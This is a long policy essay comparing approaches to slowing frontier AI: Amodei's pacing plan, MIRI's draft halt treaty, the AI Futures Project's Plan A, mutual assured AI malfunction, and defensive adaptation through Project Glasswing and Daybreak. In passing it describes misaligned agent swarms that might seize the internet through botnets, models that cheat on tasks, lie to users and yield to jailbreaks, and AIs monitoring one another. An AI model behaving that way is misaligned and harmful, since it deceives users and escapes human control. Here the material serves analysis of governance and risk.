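In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an actual slowdown, for two reasons. The use of AI to improve AI, which he calls recursive self-improvement, had sped up progress since about the summer. He had also seen from the Hugging Face attack what a swarm of misaligned agents, pursuing goals their makers did not intend, could do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

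Companies would go on training models under his plan, but would take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
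2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei's third step would start with narrow agreements, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Governments might ban AI help with biological weapons and require testing of powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI research feedback could follow. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

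Amodei (2026) would not relax chip controls to get these agreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he restates the third step as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* also quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

The figures in this plan are hard to reconcile. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he also thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, which Anthropic puts at "at least several months". If the lead is six months, an American slowdown would provide at most half of even the one-year minimum, and the rest would have to come from China slowing down too. Amodei expects a wider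 lead over the next three to five years to make room for that negotiation, but the swarm he fears could arrive within a year. The plan's evaluators and narrow agreements could begin sooner, so in the near term the plan is more useful for preparing for a slowdown than for obtaining one.

Some observers doubt that Anthropic means it. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the company had said it would support a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped "under the same conditions". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. The condition makes it easy for Anthropic to carry on. But going by the bargaining example, a developer with a short lead would also be expected to set such a condition.

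### Why a follower might wait

A follower that expects to catch up soon can refuse the leader's terms and negotiate later as an equal. The Soviet Union did roughly this when it rejected the Baruch Plan and built its own bomb. As a nuclear power, it then signed its main arms agreements with the United States, including a partial test ban in 1963 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

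Anthropic's precedent fits the same pattern. In June, it pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a slowdown, according to Scientific American. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the main one in 1987, each had hundreds of missiles to trade, and they agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

One reply is that waiting is risky for the country that is behind. If it is 12 months behind, it spends a year exposed to a capability it cannot match, and it may never catch up if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research. This reply is much weaker when the gap is only three months. Advocates of negotiating while ahead can use that as a reason to hurry, but it also means that the best time to negotiate may already have passed.

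The leader can also offer the follower things it would not get soon by waiting. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states without nuclear weapons promised never to build them, in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Many of these states had little prospect of building a bomb or were protected by an ally that had one. China's position is different because it is already close behind in AI and is building its own chip industry.

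American chips are the obvious thing to offer China, but their value to Beijing is uncertain. Washington allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided buying them to develop its own industry, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* mentions shipments in July to fill orders from the Chinese companies Tencent and ByteDance. The US official responsible for export controls called the quantity trivial.

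In a 2025 trade truce, China guaranteed supplies of rare earths (metals used in missiles, drones and many other products), and the United States reduced its tariffs in return. The truce worked because each side could hurt the other immediately and could see at once whether the other was complying. An AI agreement made now would have neither advantage if China's main concession were a limit on models it had not yet built.

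### Whether slowing down wastes the lead

The other common objection is that a country that slows down uses up the lead that gave it bargaining power. If the talks fail, it has lost months of that lead for nothing. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gives this objection some support, since the United States had strengthened its position by deploying new missiles in Europe during the dispute.

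Amodei's chip policy is meant to answer this. A country that slows its models but keeps its advantage in chips can speed up again if talks fail. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, likewise wants to prepare for talks and strengthen the American position at the same time. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose extending the lead over China to gain time and leverage. The institute's full report also recommends using the American dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification.

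How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down also depends on how China catches up. Amodei, quoted in Hindustan Times, believes distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not past them. If he is right, Chinese developers would slow down when the American models they copy stopped improving, and the lead would shrink less than the bargaining example assumes. If Chinese developers can advance just as fast on their own, it would shrink by as much as the example assumes.

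Keeping the chip controls may also make the offer less believable. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that American controls have blocked progress towards international safety rules, and that people who hope to isolate China until it accepts their bargain are in for a "rude awakening". It quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

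The first reactions to Amodei's September essay were discouraging on both sides. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global AI governance. The Soviet Union had made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan.

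A leader could reduce this suspicion by making the controls part of the deal. It might license more chips each time inspectors confirmed that China had met a commitment, and stop if they found a violation. China would then gain something at every stage, which Baruch's terms did not offer the Soviet Union. But the leader could not take back chips it had already delivered, so it would have to keep each instalment small compared with its remaining advantage.

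## The case for a treaty that pauses or halts development

The agreements described so far would let companies keep building stronger models, but more slowly and with more testing. Supporters of a halt think this could still end in disaster because they expect developers to reach superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. They argue that an AI its makers cannot control would be equally dangerous whether the United States or China built it, so a national lead would not reduce the danger.

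Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, explain the reasons for this fear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of weights adjusted in training, rather than from code written line by line. Nobody can tell from the weights with confidence why the model made a choice, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers have tried to stop their models from cheating on tasks, lying to users and yielding to jailbreaks, without full success. Scher and colleagues therefore doubt that developers will solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals they intend, before building a superintelligence. The failures are good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about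 the chance of a catastrophe, because cheating on a programming test takes far less capability than overpowering a model's developers.

The argument holds even if the probability of catastrophe is modest. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. If a country certain to win the race has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, then on the earlier values (1 for winning, 0 for a truce) it should prefer the truce if losing control is worth less than −9, the point at which racing and the truce have equal expected value (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0). Someone who values extinction at −100 should prefer the truce at any risk above about 1%. This comparison assumes that a truce is available and the other side keeps it, which is why most of the paper is about inspection and enforcement.

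A halt by one country would delay frontier AI development only briefly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep control of it, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The statement did not explain how governments would enforce a ban. The next month, Scher and colleagues published their draft to show how governments could do so.

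### The November 2025 draft agreement

Any country could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so each could block any decision. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and reviews training, and could amend the agreement without a vote by the other member countries. Inspectors would need to monitor Taiwan's chip factories, but few governments recognise Taiwan as a state. It could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

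The main limit is on the compute used to train a model.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips | Time on 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No approval needed | Up to 7 days | Up to 2 minutes |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | 7 days to 2 years | 2 minutes to 3 hours |
| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Ban | More than 2 years | More than 3 hours |

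The ban would set a training limit below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could train them further with no more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

For a training run in the middle band, the developer would give the technical body its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. On-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

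Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and the table shows that 16 chips would take two years to reach the banned level. Owners could keep running existing models on their chips, though some smaller clusters would have to move to larger sites. Governments would have 120 days to register every covered cluster, and would update the register at least every 90 days. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic given the expected timeline in an appendix to the paper, under which authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but the smallest covered clusters only by the second year.

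The draft also restricts research that would let developers get around the compute limits. The restrictions cover general training methods, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, so this monitoring is conceivable, but a secret project looking for a new method might need only a few people.

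Members would normally not supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions against any state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined the agreement. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over, and could not use the action to seize territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and could still face Protective Actions.

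These rules are weakest against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. After a tip about a secret site, the Executive Council could call a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council acts by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it. Under the draft, each of the two powers would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on threats against a nuclear-armed rival.

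Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. In one path they describe, the United States and China first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. The two countries then open secure lines between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next they test inspection methods while negotiating the limits, and the full agreement takes effect last. The early steps resemble what advocates of negotiating while ahead propose, so a government could take them without having decided on a halt.

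The agreement would have no end date, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse. A project monitored worldwide could then proceed cautiously. But the draft's articles don't include these conditions. Since the council needs consensus to change the rules, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

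### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, doubts that a halt lasting decades would hold. Its alternative scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026 and would slow development by spreading power across more companies and countries and forcing AI companies to be more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

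*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the timetable, in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

The plan described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* delays the pause because it needs capable AI to work on alignment. Developers would first build systems in which AIs monitor one another. They would then try to train honest, cooperative models as good as the best human experts and put vast numbers of them to work on alignment research. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

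*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that sufficient progress on alignment might take people hundreds or thousands of years without such help. Research done during an early pause could also be of little use later. If the world had paused before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented, much of the safety work done in the pause might not have applied to those models. The extra time would also let developers choose safer methods that need more compute. For example, governments could require models to reason in words that people can read, even if a hidden form of reasoning were more efficient.

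Plan A therefore keeps adding chips during the slowdown. If the agreement broke down, both countries could use the extra compute to race faster than before, and Gan's model suggests that growing compute makes a pause harder to sustain even while both sides comply. As a remedy, the plan would put the new American data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and the new Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could easily defend its chips there, so each would destroy them as it left and fall back on a smaller reserve whose size the two had agreed beforehand. Mongolia and Canada would have to accept sites meant to be easy for a neighbouring great power to attack.

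The same co-author reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, a halt would have about an 18% chance of lasting 25 years. The co-author's personal judgment is that the chance of a great future is 95% with a well-run ten-year Plan A, 50% with a crude ten-year limit on compute, and 20% with no slowdown.

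Scher and colleagues reject relying on AI to solve alignment because human-level models might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The approach also requires early models either to be aligned already or to do useful work without being aligned. Kokotajlo concedes some of this. The scenario includes the option of a full halt, called Plan S, and he wrote in reply to a critic that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

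### Limits that begin at a threshold

Governments might more readily sign an agreement that places few restrictions on them until a danger appears. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). If a developer's training exceeded a compute threshold, auditors would examine its models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. Development below the threshold would continue as before.

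A rule could also limit risk directly. Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum. In the example, this reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though both figures are assumptions. Gan's model also supports making such a rule international. If the leader adopts a monthly limit on risk while its rival races, the leader becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the chance that somebody causes one rises. The limit slows the leader most when its models are already very capable, so the rival can catch up at the most dangerous stage.

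A country with a lead would care greatly about what triggers a pause. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If each must stop when its own models cross the threshold, the leader stops first and loses its whole lead within six months. If both must stop when either country crosses it, the follower stays behind for as long as the pause lasts. Each country would prefer the rule that favors it, so negotiators would have to choose one before either country reached the threshold.

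Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to delay a treaty. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and a test after training may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more intrusive inspections. By then there would also be more chips to track, and perhaps secret government data centres. Anthropic's inconclusive tests of biological knowledge support the claim that danger is hard to predict. A compute threshold avoids that problem because inspectors can estimate a training run's size before it starts, but size is only a rough guide to danger.

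Plan A would partly avoid this difficulty. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summarises the idea as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". If both governments could see all the research, they could tighten the limits when the evidence changed, instead of fixing every trigger in advance.

### Lost benefits and limits on research

A halt would delay the medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth that stronger AI might bring. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, the loss of the American lead, and the damage to industry and financial markets, but argue that people could still use existing models and build specialised ones. "We’re not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, arguing that people must avoid the risks to enjoy the growth. Fewer benefits would be lost under Plan A than under a full halt, because models could reach the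 level of top experts, but the risk would be higher. Anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is tiny will find neither delay justified. The available estimates of that chance are mostly expert opinion.

The limits on research are harder to defend in a free society. Scher and colleagues call such limits "normally a bad idea" but see no way to stop progress without them. Their main precedent is a 1946 US law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech.

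The draft treaty could also help a government monitor or punish researchers for political reasons. Scher and colleagues answer that a race is worse for freedom, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

Plan A, by contrast, would make almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs public, mainly to help governments and companies make better decisions, according to *AI 2040 transparency plan*. A critic replying to the AI Futures Project announcement objected that somebody might then publish a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to restrictions if there was enough political support. Another reader pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could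 use it in secret. Neither plan deals well with the possibility of such a method, because the draft agreement depends on finding small groups of researchers and Plan A depends on those groups making slow enough progress.

The outcome of this dispute also determines whether the training limits can stay where they are. Scher and colleagues assume that without research limits, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by two-thirds each year. After a little over four years, 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and 16 undeclared H100s could complete the training in a week. The head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately, but only for 30 days unless the United States and China both approved. Repeated cuts would eventually bring ordinary consumer computers under inspection, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong. Their plan can therefore work for decades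 only if the research limits work for that long too.

### Force against outsiders and the lack of political will

A strike on a non-member's data centre would be an attack on a country that had never accepted the rules. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and treating a training run as one would be a large step. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Those cases show that governments sometimes use force against a dangerous programme. They are less useful as a guide to dealing with a target such as Russia, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

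Scher and colleagues reply that a threat is more likely to deter, and less likely to have to be carried out, if it is stated openly. They also expect most countries to join in order to get chips. This is plausible for the many countries that depend on foreign chips, but less so for a country that could make its own. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

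The lack of political will is a more immediate obstacle. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and in September 2026 Trump rejected even a slowdown. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening and thinks the chance of catastrophe would still be about 15% if it did. Scher and colleagues argue that leaders could change their minds once they understood the danger, and that a treaty text should be ready when they do.

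Waiting for that moment could make Scher and colleagues' draft less effective. The draft focuses on training because, when they wrote it, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. If Amodei is right that AI has since begun to speed up that research, a halt that began now would also have to control what existing models do, and Scher and colleagues do not know how hard it would be to check compliance with those controls.

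## The case for deterrence or adaptation instead of a treaty

Few governments show signs of wanting a halt, so some strategists look for protection that doesn't depend on a treaty. One group expects the threat of sabotage to keep any country from racing to superintelligence. Another expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever treaties governments sign, and would use the months before that happens to strengthen defences.

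### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the first idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

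They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. Rivals could not rely on its promise to hold back, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three put the case to American readers by imagining Beijing in the lead and asking how the United States might reasonably respond.

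Nuclear deterrence works differently, as a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage to the attacker if it doesn't, *I* the loss from striking regardless of the outcome, and *V* the gain from success. Striking is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With *I* at 1 and *D* at 100, the gain must exceed 102 if the strike has a 50% chance of success, and 910 if it has a 10% chance. Each side can therefore make itself safe by protecting its own missiles, and can then wait safely. In a race to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, waiting is not safe, because the loser may have nothing left to retaliate with.

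Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that rivals under MAIM act before a project is finished, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme, so MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They add that deterrence works even if a state can't tell who sabotaged its project, since the risk of losing the project is enough to deter it.

A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* defends the paper by arguing that the threat to a rival comes from the gap in capability, and that even a short lead in time can become a large gap if progress accelerates. If using AI for AI research made progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would contain five years of progress at the old speed. By this reasoning, Anthropic's preferred lead of 12 to 24 months and growing would be the situation most likely to provoke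 an attack.

### Whether rivals can see the project

MAIM requires rivals to notice a dangerous project in time. Data centres are easier to detect because they are large and give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja also say most AI companies have lax security, so spies can learn a good deal. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that chips and buildings are a poor guide to progress, which also comes from better algorithms and data. For example, American officials said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1. A government might also see a stockpile of chips meant for ordinary cloud computing and wrongly conclude that a rival is preparing a bid for dominance.

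R1 only partly supports this objection. It showed that a follower could catch up unnoticed, but MAIM needs governments to notice a leader pulling away. Governments can follow a leader's research more easily if its companies sell their models to the public, but not if the companies keep their best models to themselves.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, which later drafted the halt agreement, calls this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to respond unless it can see when a rival crosses a line, but it needs a credible threat to get the inspections that would let it see this.

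### Whether they can stop it

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model, and the chips are spread among many sites and owners. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. In war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly, though MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

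A delay may not deter a state that expects to dominate its rivals if it succeeds. Suppose dominance is worth 19 times what the state would lose if rivals wrecked its project. The expected gain then exceeds the expected loss if the chance of success is above 5% (at 5%, 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1), so sabotage would have to work at least 95% of the time to deter the attempt. A cautious government might be deterred even with a chance of success above 5%, but one that expects a rival to dominate it otherwise might go ahead with a chance below 5%.

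Threatening wider attacks would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also raise the risk of war. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if better surveillance and security made covert and cyber operations impractical, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

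Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a project. A state that has to protect its data centres spends money and effort that would otherwise go into research, and one that refuses all transparency reveals its intentions. The war games fit this answer fairly well, because both sides slowed down. But slowing a rival achieves less than deterring it, and governments would have to keep attacking each other's AI industries for years.

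### Whether they agree on what would provoke an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is fully autonomous AI research, not research in which AI assists people. MIRI thinks a state that waited for a rival to cross that line would have almost no time to react. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite problem, in which a country moves towards the line in steps too small to justify an attack. In the research feedback that Amodei described in September 2026, people still directed much of the work, so a rival would have had trouble telling whether anyone had crossed the line.

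In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months or years between autonomous research and superintelligence, and that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is some evidence that vague threats can deter, but it is less useful for AI, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, while a breakthrough can happen inside one company without any visible sign.

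Wildeford and Delaney use the same American policy as an argument against MAIM. If China believes that a serious cyberattack might bring nuclear retaliation, it should also hesitate to sabotage American data centres. The threat of sabotage would then restrain China's AI development but not that of the United States.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, fears that two governments watching for an ambiguous signal would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for this danger, since frightened states might attack even without a written doctrine. Their answer holds only if governments expect a sudden leap. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, and he expects superintelligence to come unevenly, through many small advances. If he is right, announcing MAIM could create a fear governments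 do not yet have.

### How much coordination deterrence needs

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal form of MAIM requires no new treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. In these more stable forms, deterrence looks more like a way to enforce an agreement than a substitute for one. The two countries would discuss red lines and agree on an order of responses, from mild to severe, so that an early one would serve as a warning. They would build data centres away from cities to limit deaths in an attack, and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival took it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

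Mazarr proposes almost the reverse. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse, defend and duplicate its infrastructure so that an attack could not succeed. They would also try to stay level in AI and prepare society for accidents and misuse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

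The two approaches are hard to combine. If Washington fortified its data centres on Mazarr's advice, a Chinese government that accepted MAIM might conclude that it was running out of time to act. The two governments would therefore need to explain to each other why they were building as they were, even if they decided not to seek a treaty.

### Adapting before a capability spreads

Mazarr's preparations for misuse would be worthwhile even if no government ever threatened another. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. They present it as a complement to controls on development, which block good uses along with bad ones and become less practical as the number of developers grows.

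In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, favors making the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to prevent the spread indefinitely. She is responding to the common argument that governments must keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals because AI will help them cause enormous harm.

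An adaptation buffer is a lead that defenders use to prepare before others reach the same capability. Suppose defenders need seven months to find and fix the security holes that a new model could exploit. If others reach the same capability after nine months, the defenders finish with two months to spare. If others need only three months, attackers have four months in which some holes are still open. Export controls and secrecy can lengthen the buffer, so people who favour adaptation need not oppose these measures, but they do oppose treating the delay as the solution.

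The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend a similar policy but start from a different forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a tool that people can keep under control. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan writes that its transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, and warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

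Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises resilience as having four parts: protecting democratic institutions and civil society, building the technical and policy skills that defence requires, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that make sense only if people keep control of it. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that restricting the spread of AI relies on a single chokepoint. One leaked or independently built model defeats the restriction, whereas resilience requires an attacker to get past many separate defences. The essay also concedes that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, partly because rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society.

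Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy is less reassuring about misuse than about jobs. A hospital may take years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal needs only a capable model to break into the hospital's computers. Defenders could therefore have only months to prepare, even if the forecast is right.

### What defenders did with Mythos and Daybreak

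This approach was tried in cybersecurity in 2026. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview so that about 50 organisations could repair important software before other people had similar models.

By 22 May, the partners and Anthropic had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla patched 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as a comparable scan of version 148 had found with an older Claude model. It also reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems.

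Repairs were much slower outside the partner companies. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that by the same date Anthropic had told the maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, and that maintainers had confirmed fixes for 97, or about 6%. Anyone may use these projects' code, but they often have few staff. At that pace, the remaining fixes would take nearly two years, though this estimate is probably too pessimistic because some of the reports may have been only days old. The 97 evidently excludes repairs that partners made to their own products, since Mozilla alone made more than that.

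In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) is suspicious of the results. He finds it strange that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and objects that Anthropic won't release the details others need to check its claims. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, withholding Mythos gave defenders less time than it seemed to, because attackers could already do much the same with other models.

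Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes two tiers of access for approved defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak program. Blue provides a general model with its safeguards adjusted for security work, and Red provides specialised models for riskier research. In a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI said it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Wider access reaches more defenders, but it also gives impostors more chances to get in.

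Daybreak is also meant to help with the repairs. More than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, have joined Patch the Planet, an effort to fix reported flaws, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. These figures don't measure how many systems became safer.

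Together, the two programs are good evidence that people with early access can find flaws and that an organisation with engineers ready can fix them in weeks. They are only weak evidence that a whole society can adapt before the lead ends, because a fix doesn't protect hospitals, water companies and government offices until they install it.

### Shared defences, and harm that arrives first

Adaptation needs less agreement than a treaty, but it still involves other countries. In June Anthropic extended its program to about 150 more organisations, which the Cloud Security Alliance says are in over 15 countries, but an American company still decides which foreign hospitals or banks get help first. A repair to open-source software protects Chinese users as well as American ones, but a warning about an attack in progress helps only the governments that receive it. An incident channel is meant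 to deliver those warnings.

Rivals have some reason to share warnings when a third party threatens both. Since 2019, American and Chinese experts have met in unofficial talks run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects participants' essays on whether the two countries could coordinate against AI misuse by non-state groups. The two governments could warn each other of a terrorist plot without revealing how their best models work. Sharing a software flaw is more delicate, because the other government's hackers might exploit it.

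Biological weapons are harder to adapt to than software attacks. An engineer can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but people have to test, manufacture and administer a vaccine. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. A lead of several months would be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. It would be more useful for measures that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and screening of DNA orders, if governments had begun them before the capability appeared.

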